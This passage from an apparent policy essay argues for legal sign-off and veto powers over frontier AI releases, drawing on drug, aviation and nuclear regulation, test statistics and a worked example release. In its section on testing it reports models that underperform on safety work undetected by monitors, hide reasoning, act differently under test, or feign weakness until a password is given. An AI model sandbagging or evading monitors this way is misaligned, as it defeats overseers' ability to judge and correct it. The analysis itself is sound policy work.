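Agreed criteria also help reviewers defend a refusal. A Qualified Person who rejects a batch of weak tablets can cite the registered strength limit, whereas Thiokol's engineers had only a temperature limit they had proposed the night before Challenger's launch.

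Courts also need criteria, because a judge can more easily tell whether an agency applied its own rule than whether a drug works. In 1970 the FDA issued a regulation that defined an "adequate and well-controlled" trial. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could withdraw a drug without a hearing if the manufacturer's studies plainly failed the precise parts of that definition. Where the definition was vague, the manufacturer kept its right to a hearing.

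### Vetoes that came before the standards

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines could refuse approval decades before they wrote some of their best-known standards.

| Field | Power to refuse | A standard written later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1926: Congress lets the Commerce Department certify aircraft | 1982: the one-in-a-billion limit | 56 years |
| Nuclear plants | 1954: Congress requires licences for private reactors | 1986: numerical safety goals | 32 years |
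| Medicines | 1938: the FDA can refuse an unsafe drug | 1970: the definition of a well-controlled trial | 32 years |

The table understates how prepared the early regulators were. The Commerce Department published basic airworthiness rules before the end of 1926, and the Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria for reactors in 1971. But the first reviewers had to judge many products with little more to guide them than a general duty to keep the public safe.

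Having a veto helped regulators write better rules. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's ability to set new testing rules depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. The FDA's standards also developed along with pharmacology and experimental methods, and cancer researchers outside the agency strongly influenced its view of how to test drugs in phases.

#### What the interval cost

Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA let thousands of medicines onto the market without requiring proof that they worked. It later reviewed about 3,400 of these products and judged more than 1,000 ineffective. The review lasted into the 1980s, and patients could buy many of these drugs in the meantime.

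In aviation and nuclear power, regulators often learned what to require from accidents. Britain certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, after it passed the strength tests of the day. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight and killed 56 people, because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal cabin. Regulators then wrote stricter rules on metal fatigue. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted detailed fire-protection rules five years later.

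These costs are a reason to write standards quickly, but a poor reason to withhold the veto until the standards are ready. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market before such standards existed, under a law that required drugs to be safe without defining how safe.

The precedent is weaker for AI because a single failure might do far more damage. A design fault in an airliner usually kills the people on one or two aircraft before investigators find it. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, regulators would learn what they should have required, but much too late to prevent it. They would also have less time to learn, since developers release new frontier models every few months.

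Carpenter and Ezell add that drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Reviewers routinely check for liver damage, for example, and can estimate its probability. People who test AI models have to imagine many of the dangers first. Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell still expect better tests and experience with milder rules to make approval regulation for AI more practical.

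### When an imperfect test is good enough

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on which models to release. A simple decision model shows when this happens.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe, *B* the benefit of releasing a safe model and *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Refusing a model counts as zero. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss:

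(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

Now assume that 2 per cent of models are unsafe. A test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe models, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Unsafe | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Share that is unsafe | 0.45% | 14% | 2% |

A pass lowers the risk from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent, and a fail raises it to about 14 per cent. Even so, six out of seven models that fail are safe. Whether the reviewer should act on the result depends on how large the loss is compared with the benefit:

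| *L*/*B* | Release if the risk is below | Model passes | Model fails | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Release | Release | Always release |
| 99 | 1% | Release | Refuse | Follow the test |
| 990 | About 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse | Never release |

The test changes the decision only in the middle row, but that row covers a wide range of opinions. The reviewer should follow the test whenever the loss is between about 6 and 220 times the benefit, so an official who thinks the loss is 7 times the benefit and one who thinks it is 210 times would still agree on every release.

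Outside that range, a committee can't settle the disagreement by negotiating over the decision. Someone who puts the ratio at 990 needs a test that catches about 96 per cent of unsafe models instead of 80.

The figure of 2 per cent is also a guess, because nobody has a record of thousands of frontier models from which to estimate it. If 10 per cent of models were unsafe, one that passed would still have a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, and at a ratio of 99 the reviewer should refuse it. The bills in Congress don't settle when to refuse a model either. A trigger of 50 deaths defines how large a harm must be, but the reviewer also needs to know what probability of that harm is too high.

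The model usually overstates the loss from refusing a release, because a developer can often repair an AI system and submit it again. If the developer can do so reliably and the delay loses only a tenth of the benefit, the ratio of the loss from an unsafe release to the loss from refusing becomes ten times as large. An official who put that ratio at 1 and wanted to release everything should then follow the test, because the effective ratio is 10.

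### What tests can establish

A criterion as strict as aviation's one in a billion would be of little use if nobody could tell whether a model met it. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

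(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a test finds no dangerous answers, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate. The same rule of thumb is used for rare side effects in drug trials. After 30,000 attempts without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

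Two classic papers from 1993 reached discouraging conclusions about software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy running continuously would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

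Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have the same confidence in a billion hours of safe operation, an engineer would need to observe a billion hours of it or have strong reasons to trust the software from the start.

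A developer's good record is fairly weak evidence that its next release will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini used a formula by which someone who has seen *n* successful products out of *n* should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe would be 1 in 12. The formula also assumes that the products are similar, which is doubtful when each model can do things the last one could not.

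AI developers can test on a much larger scale than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they pointed out that engineers then have to worry more about whether the test itself is right.

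#### Why AI tests rarely meet the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often create thousands of prompts by rewording a much smaller number. If 30,000 prompts come from 300 ideas, and the model handles all versions of an idea in the same way, the testers have run only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

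Customers also use a model in ways that testers don't. They connect it to other software and give it tasks that last for hours. A few look for a jailbreak, and once they find one they can repeat it or publish it. The failure rate on a random sample of prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will succeed.

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. Two reports from late 2026 strengthened this concern. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading their reasoning see less of what the models are doing. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance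 on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without revealing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. That study did not cover tests of dangerous abilities, but a model that underperformed in such a test would look safer than it was.

In the decision model, this would lower the share of unsafe models that the test catches. If the share fell from 80 to 40 per cent, a model that passed would have a 1.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. At a ratio of 99, the right policy would change from following the test to releasing nothing. A reviewer who doesn't know how good the test is can't tell which policy is right.

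Tests are much better at supporting a decision to block a launch than a decision to approve one, because one dangerous answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence of a problem, while thousands of safe answers are weak evidence that a model is safe.

When no test can prove a product safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest choices for society: use it with limited confidence, do without it, or accept, at least at first, a less demanding requirement. They regarded the choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and objected to engineers presenting it as a technical one.

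### Criteria that already exist for AI

Governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves by loosely defined conditions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI.

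#### Developers' capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers particular safeguards. For example, a company might promise stronger protections once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that these thresholds are only a proxy for risk. Reaching a threshold indicates that harm is possible, but usually not how likely it is, which also depends on how many people would try and what else they would need. Britain's nuclear industry has limits on the risk itself, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

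Thresholds still have a practical advantage, because testers can measure an ability before anyone has used it to cause harm. But Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a threshold as a reason not to release a model, and others as a signal to add safeguards.

Some criteria are more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that accepts a system for release only if it answers fewer than 5 per cent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test named MASK. A reviewer could apply both limits easily. But a model that answered 4 per cent of the restricted questions would meet the first limit, even if those answers were the most dangerous ones. The developer also allows for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk that a benchmark reveals. The paper argues that the developer should set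 thresholds for those decisions too.

Developers also choose these criteria for themselves. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises this problem about models that companies use to develop newer models. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but doubts that a company's own assessment is enough.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a more complete procedure for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to the following steps:

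1. The developer defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.
3. It adds a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, testers may not have found its full abilities, and users may get round its safeguards.
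4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
5. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance. This makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch. A safety engineer could point to a limit the company had already sent to the AI Office. The company can still change the limit, but must record what it changed and why.

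The code doesn't make companies' criteria consistent. One company could refuse to release a model while a rival released an equally dangerous one, even if both followed their own frameworks. Signing the code also doesn't guarantee that a company carries out every step well. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the code, and she and her colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lack a safety margin.

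#### China's pass marks

China already checks some AI services against numerical criteria. A company must complete a safety assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), supports this process. It took effect in November 2025 and includes these requirements:

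| What assessors check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The model's output | At least 90 per cent of sampled content contains none of 31 types of risk |
| Sources of training data | The company rejects a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful |
| Questions for testing output | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |

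The last requirement stops a company from making its model look safe by having it refuse everything. Together, the numbers guide the developer and protect the reviewer, as a limit on tablet strength does. The service fails if only 89 per cent of its output is acceptable.

But most of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's output, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination or copyright infringement. None specifically covers the ability to help build a weapon, break into computers or escape human control. The pass mark would also be far too low for some of those dangers. A service could pass with prohibited content in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers, which may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions for making a virus.

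China's standard shows that a government can write numerical criteria for AI where assessors can recognise a bad answer. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could write them for rare catastrophes. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how well the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements in a competitive and fast-moving industry.

### Substitutes for agreed criteria

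A regulator could use other grounds for a decision while it lacks agreed criteria. Four candidates meet the three needs to different degrees:

| Substitute | Does the developer know what to do? | Can the reviewer resist pressure? | Can a court check the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety case judged by experts | Partly | Only if the experts are independent | Partly |
| No added risk over released models | Yes, if the comparison is fixed | Yes, if measurements are clear | Yes |
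| Required procedures | Yes | Yes, if the developer missed a step | Yes |
| Time-limited refusal with written reasons | After the first refusal | Partly | Yes |

#### A safety case judged by experts

Experts would look for weaknesses in the developer's safety case. This is the most flexible substitute for agreed acceptance criteria, because the people writing the rules don't have to anticipate new kinds of models.

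Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for AI safety cases immature. They also warn that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that no safety case can rule out a danger nobody has thought of. Two careful experts may read the same argument and disagree. If the developer chooses the experts, it can look for ones who find its argument convincing. A court can check whether the regulator considered the main objections, but would struggle to decide which expert was right.

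#### No added risk over released models

A regulator could approve any model that is no more dangerous than those already available. European transport regulation uses a similar principle for new systems. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison when it defended Fable 5.

By comparing new models with older ones, a regulator could approve most ordinary releases quickly, which answers the objection that it would hold up harmless models. The comparison does not help with a model more capable than any other, which is where a veto matters most. It also depends on the older models having been safe enough.

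The choice of comparison affects how much risk reviewers accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models or competitors' models. If reviewers compare each model with the previous one and accept a 10 per cent increase in risk each time because it seems small, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the same fixed group of older ones.

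#### Required procedures

An AI regulator could judge the development process, as the FAA does for complex software. It could require certain tests, outside reviews and security measures, and refuse to approve a release if the developer left one out. Developers would know what they had to do, and a court could check whether they had met each requirement.

But following the procedures doesn't prove that a product is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) criticised aviation regulators for demanding an extremely low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that the rate had been met. They were also astonished that engineers still couldn't agree on what following a major safety standard proved about the finished system.

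Aviation's experience is more encouraging than this criticism suggests. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at the British aviation authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Airlines have since flown the A320 for decades with a good safety record. That does not prove that the certification procedures made the aircraft safe, but regulators evidently could make reasonable decisions about software they could not fully verify.

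Procedural requirements are not enough when a developer has completed every step and the results are still alarming. If the law requires only the steps, the regulator has no legal ground to refuse the release.

#### Time-limited refusal with written reasons

A regulator could refuse a model for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and explain what worries it and what evidence would change its mind. This addresses the objection that a veto without criteria could block a useful model indefinitely for no clear reason. It also limits the harm from mistakes, because wrongly refusing a safe model would delay its benefits by two months, unless the regulator renewed the refusal.

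A court could check whether the regulator had evidence for its concern, considered the developer's reply and treated similar models alike, without having to decide whether the model was safe. Written reasons would protect the reviewer less than a numerical limit does, but they would make it harder for a minister to overrule the reviewer quietly.

If the model goes on sale automatically when a time-limited refusal expires, the developer can wait it out, as a drug company could before 1962. If the regulator can renew the refusal without new reasons, the time limit has little effect. A law could allow renewal only if the regulator identifies a new danger or the developer has not supplied the evidence requested.

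Published reasons could also become criteria over time. If a regulator refused one model because testers could not measure its full abilities, the next developer would know to solve that problem before applying. Reasons would become criteria only if the regulator also published its reasons for approving models. Other developers learned little from the unexplained return of Fable 5 about how to avoid the same suspension.

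## Which features of industrial sign-off fit AI releases

Medicines are easier to regulate than frontier AI models. A drug is one molecule, one company sponsors it, and its trials take place in hospitals where outsiders can see them. A rule that works well for medicines, aircraft or reactors may therefore depend on conditions that AI lacks.

### What approval regulation assumes

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make the FDA's system workable and compare them with AI as it stood in 2024:

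| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what the product is | A molecule stays the same | Developers and customers keep modifying models, and nobody has settled when a changed model counts as new |
| The regulator knows whom to watch | Companies register a drug before human trials | The main developers are well known, but many others adapt and deploy their models |
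| Tests can measure the main risks | Researchers know most of the side effects to look for | There are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Outsiders can see the testing | Hospitals, funders and statisticians take part | Developers document their tests inconsistently and have reasons to share little |
| Unapproved products are hard to hide | Insurers rarely pay for them | A company can use a model without announcing it, or move abroad |

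They consider two problems the most serious: enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of indicators for catastrophic risk. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Close supervision also takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

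Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an unreported run, and the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They also point out that American drug regulation began without a general veto. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines from sale, and it gained the power to refuse new ones in 1938. But they concede that if AI regulators also started with milder rules, a catastrophe in the meantime might be hard to recover from.

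### Where AI differs from the older industries

A headache pill has one intended use, but people use the same AI model for tax returns and cancer research. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's methods fit individual applications of AI much better than the general-purpose models underneath, because nobody can list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. It suggested looking to financial regulation instead. Its objection to copying the FDA's overall judgement of benefit against risk is a good one, but a regulator could ask only whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or might escape its developer's control. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is similarly narrow, covering flooding but not fire. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that such dangers come from a model's abilities,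 whatever its intended use.

An unsold drug can sit on a shelf for years with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, but a model is worth stealing as soon as it works, and it can also cause harm while its developer uses it. Helen Toner of CSET, in remarks republished by the advocacy group Encode AI, says many of the most worrying risks come from use inside companies. She argues that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would make outside experts wait longer to examine the models. Her objection is strong against a veto that applies only to release, but a veto that also covered training and internal use would largely answer it.

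In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky asks, "How do you recall bytes when something goes wrong?" Nobody can recall published weights. A regulator couldn't even protect new users, whereas the FDA protected new patients when it restricted the gene therapy Elevidys. Publishing weights therefore needs a separate decision and stronger evidence than ordinary release.

AI models also typically stay current for only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. A six-week review would take up 9 to 14 per cent of that time, and a ten-month review, the FDA's standard for a new drug, at least two-thirds. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Manufacturers are still designing and building the aircraft for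 much of that time, so the comparison exaggerates the problem, but it does suggest that an AI regulator would have to start work before training ends.

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that make them. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, a little less than Britain spent on its nuclear regulator in 2022. If an AI regulator made up for a shortage of experts by delegating safety checks to the companies, as the FAA does, it would recreate Boeing's conflict of interest in an industry with far less experience of being regulated.

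Finally, a country can require every model sold there to pass a review, including foreign ones, but it can't stop a foreign company from using a dangerous model in its own country. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. They find an encouraging precedent in Europe, which once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard. Small countries have less influence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that AI companies might leave the British market if Britain alone imposed requirements they didn't already meet.

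A veto would also reduce a leading country's advantage somewhat, but less than critics sometimes imply. If every release waits six weeks while the developer keeps working on the next model, each one comes out six weeks late, but the delays don't add up. A regulator that often stopped training would reduce the country's lead more.

### The features compared

| Feature | Industrial case | Form for AI | Does it transfer? |
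|---|---|---|---|
| No release without approval | New medicines since 1962 | The most capable models stay unreleased until a regulator approves them | With changes |
| An identifiable signatory | The EU's Qualified Person | One officer in the company certifies each model | As it stands |
| Protection of pay, post and right to speak | NASA's separately funded engineers, EU device rules | The company can't punish the officer for refusing | With changes |
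| Full access to information | The 737 MAX, where the FAA lacked it | The regulator runs the model itself and reads internal test records | With changes |
| Permission in stages | Drug trials | Separate decisions on training, internal use, release and publication of weights | With changes |
| Inspectors on site | Nuclear power plants | Government evaluators work inside the company | With changes |
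| Power to withdraw | Medicines, grounded aircraft | The regulator orders the developer to switch a model off | As it stands for hosted models, not at all for published weights |
| A route for dissent | NASA's formal dissent | Staff can take an objection above the people planning the launch | As it stands |
| Published reasons | The FDA's memos on Elevidys | The regulator explains approvals, refusals and overrides | With changes |

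For AI, approval has to happen before the moment of sale and should cover only models with dangerous abilities. Staged permission also needs different stages, because a drug trial exposes more people at each phase, whereas an AI model can become more dangerous during training, before anyone outside the company has used it.

The law can require a named person to sign off on a release almost regardless of the technology. But a Qualified Person usually checks a batch of medicine against registered limits, while an AI officer would often have to sign off on a judgement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes requiring a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to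 class as minor. At Boeing, such a record might have shown that the chief project engineer approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing about the ten-second pilot response.

If a released model later caused harm, reviewers would judge whether the officer had answered the warnings and considered the evidence, not only the outcome. Otherwise officers might refuse releases to avoid blame, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

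The officer would also need unusual financial protection. A Qualified Person's salary doesn't normally depend on one batch, but an AI company's safety officer may own shares that rise in value after a successful launch. A law could require the company to pay the officer in cash and to get the regulator's consent before dismissing her. For other employees, *Certified Safe* recommends banning agreements that stop them from criticising a company over risk. The company also couldn't retaliate by withholding shares they had already earned.

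A regulator could get better access to an AI model than the FAA gets to an aircraft, because it can run its own copy and repeat the company's tests. But it would also need to check that customers get the same model. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have likewise built models that imitate weaker ones until a user enters a password. Inspectors would therefore need to see the computers that serve customers as well as the test results. They would spend their time reading logs and talking to staff rather than walking around a plant.

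Publicly explaining in full why a release was refused could teach criminals what the model can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary of each decision, including the name of anyone who overrode a warning, and giving the evidence to an outside supervisor. The supervisor would also keep the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

### A scheme with gates before, during and after training

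The most detailed plan for AI approvals is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*. He borrows most of it from the FAA and imagines an agency called the Federal AI Administration:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models that need more than 10²⁶ calculations go further.
2. Before training starts, a board of officials and outside experts reviews the model's design, the security of the data centres and the developer's safety measures. The developer must also forecast what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
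3. During training, the developer compares the model with those forecasts. The board can pause the run if the model turns out far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the agency writes the requirements for release and the developer plans how to meet them.
4. After training, the developer carries out the tests and the agency repeats a sample. If the model passes, the agency issues a document that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.
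5. After release, the developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model. The agency can inspect the company and suspend or revoke its permission.

The forecasts are Salvador's most original idea. A regulator could use them as a warning sign before anyone agrees on exactly which abilities are too dangerous, because a developer that can't predict what its model will do has less reason to be confident that the model is safe. A developer could try to avoid a pause by overstating the abilities it expects, but it would then have to pay for stronger security.

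Salvador identifies five difficulties that need much more work. A company might secretly use an unapproved model. The agency might fail to write a complete list of requirements, or the developer might have no reliable way to show that it meets them. The process might weaken America's lead in AI. The computing threshold will also become less useful as developers learn to build better models with less computing power. One 2023 model outperformed the best model of 2021 on a widely used test, despite being a fortieth of its size.

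#### Revisions and alternatives since 2025

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing a similar system more gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit risk assessments and perhaps eventually get permission. This gives a new agency time to hire and learn, but it relies on nothing terrible happening during the years when developers only have to notify the government.

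Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by having each company publish who can stop a model, when that arrangement took effect, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop a model. Contracts could later give an outsider that power, and laws could make it permanent. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. A company could publish its answers next week, which is an advantage over a licensing law, but doing so wouldn't give anyone else a veto.

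Kierans and colleagues rely more on documentation and lawsuits. American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what its competitors did. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the boat had no working radio receiver, although this was common at the time. Voluntary AI standards could therefore acquire legal force without a new law. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. In 1957, Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available, but this did not limit the damage an accident could cause. Liability is therefore better used alongside a veto than in place of one.

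Lawyers also disagree about whether an American veto would be constitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system modelled on the FAA, FDA or NRC would be constitutional. If courts treat a model as a form of speech, opponents could invoke the First Amendment's ban on "prior restraint", which stops the government from requiring permission before people express something. In comments on a bill for private auditors, the Cato Institute suggests limiting the rules to a list of catastrophic harms and otherwise keeping them neutral about content, and a veto with the same limits would be easier to defend.

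### One release under a combined design

Suppose a developer called Northgate wants to train and sell a model called Marlin. The law combines Salvador's gates with features of the older systems, and its default rule becomes stricter as mistakes become harder to undo:

| Decision | Who signs for Northgate | Who signs for the regulator | If the regulator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | Safety officer | Lead reviewer | Training starts after 30 days |
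| Use the model widely inside the company | Safety officer | Lead reviewer | Use starts after 14 days |
| Sell access to vetted organisations | Safety officer and chief executive | Lead reviewer | Marlin stays inside Northgate |
| Sell access to everyone | Safety officer and chief executive | Head of the agency | Only vetted organisations can use it |
| Publish the weights | Safety officer and chief executive | Head of the agency, after public advice from outside experts | The weights stay private |

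In February, Northgate's safety officer signs a forecast that the AI model Marlin will complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training. In April it completes 62 per cent. An inspector who works in the building sees the result the same day, and the safety officer stops the run. The chief executive wants to continue because thousands of expensive chips are idle. He can't overrule her, but he can appeal to the regulator's lead reviewer, who has ten days to decide. The reviewer lets training resume once Northgate has restricted access to the weights and revised its forecast.

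During the rest of the run, Northgate and the regulator agree in writing on the test results Marlin needs for release. Training ends in June. The safety officer and the lead reviewer then approve wide internal use, on condition that Northgate logs everything Marlin does.

Northgate applies for release on 1 August, with results that meet the agreed limits. The regulator repeats one test in ten without revealing which ones. A biologist on its staff objects that Northgate's testers didn't try hard enough to get Marlin to explain how to modify a virus. The lead reviewer disagrees, so the biologist files a formal dissent with the head of the agency, who must answer in writing within a week.

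The head of the agency partly agrees with the biologist. In mid-September the lead reviewer approves sales to vetted organisations, but the head refuses general release for up to 60 days. She publishes the test that would change her mind if Marlin passed it. Specialists must spend 500 hours trying to get the dangerous information. Northgate could ask a court to review the refusal, but decides the test would be quicker. Marlin passes, and the head approves general release in late October. If she had overruled the biologist, the public would have seen her name and reasons.

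Northgate also asks to publish the weights. The outside experts advise against it, and the head refuses. In December a customer discovers a jailbreak. The safety officer can switch Marlin off without asking anyone, as a reactor operator can shut down a reactor, but she needs the lead reviewer's agreement to restart it. If she does not switch it off, the regulator can suspend Marlin for ten days, and must then publish its findings or let the model return.

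The public waits about 12 weeks for Marlin, and roughly half of that comes from one biologist's objection. If Marlin was safe all along, the extra weeks cost Northgate money and kept a useful tool from its customers. The design also can't catch a danger that Northgate, the inspectors and the regulator's specialists all fail to test for.

### The case against any veto

Delaying a medicine harms patients with one disease, but delaying a general-purpose model could slow drug discovery, the reading of medical scans and the search for software flaws all at once. Critics point to medical AI, where a review cited in RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) found 97 per cent of AI devices for eye care available in the European Union and only 8 per cent in the United States. Javorsky supports an FDA for AI, but acknowledges that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell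 about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and that regulatory costs shut out many small companies.

A veto also gives politicians leverage over companies. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions, at first over safety and later over speech, while a company waits to earn anything from its model. The Cato Institute (2026) expects officials to punish companies they dislike. Established companies can better afford the cost of approval, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that a certificate would give at most "a false sense of security", since even developers can't predict all of their models' failures. Long reviews give politicians more chances to interfere, and large companies with good lawyers and friends in government cope best with both the delay and the interference.

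The best reply is that the American government already has a veto and used it on Claude Fable 5, without published criteria or a deadline. Sexton argues that a law would replace improvised decisions with predictable ones. If Congress abolished the improvised power instead, as opponents could propose, some version of it would probably return, because any president would be likely to act when advisers warned that a new model could help attackers shut down hospitals.

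Rules can reduce the delay by having the regulator start during training and look only for a few catastrophic dangers, which leaves much less to do at the end. Europe also requires certificates for all but the lowest-risk devices, so the figures on eye-care devices mostly compare two approval systems. They are evidence against the FDA's way of reviewing medical AI more than against approval itself. Regulators could also use AI to work faster. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) proposes a standard way for an agency's AI agents to communicate with an applicant's. An agency that used this to review frontier models would be relying on the kind of product it was judging, so a person should still check the evidence and sign.

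The worry that approval costs will shut out small companies is weaker for the most capable AI models. The Cato Institute puts the cost of bringing a complex, high-risk medical device to market at tens of millions of dollars. By 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, training one of the most capable AI models cost more than $100 million. A company that can't afford the approval probably couldn't afford the training either. This would change if dangerous models became cheap to train and the regulator lowered its threshold to cover them.

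The hardest objection to answer is that a government could misuse a veto for political ends. Time limits, written reasons and appeals to a court would make misuse more visible and shorten the harm, and a regulator that may refuse a model only over listed dangers has less leverage over companies. But President Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without stating a legal cause, even though Congress designed the agency to be independent. An administration that wanted to punish an AI company could appoint regulators who would keep delaying its releases by demanding more tests.
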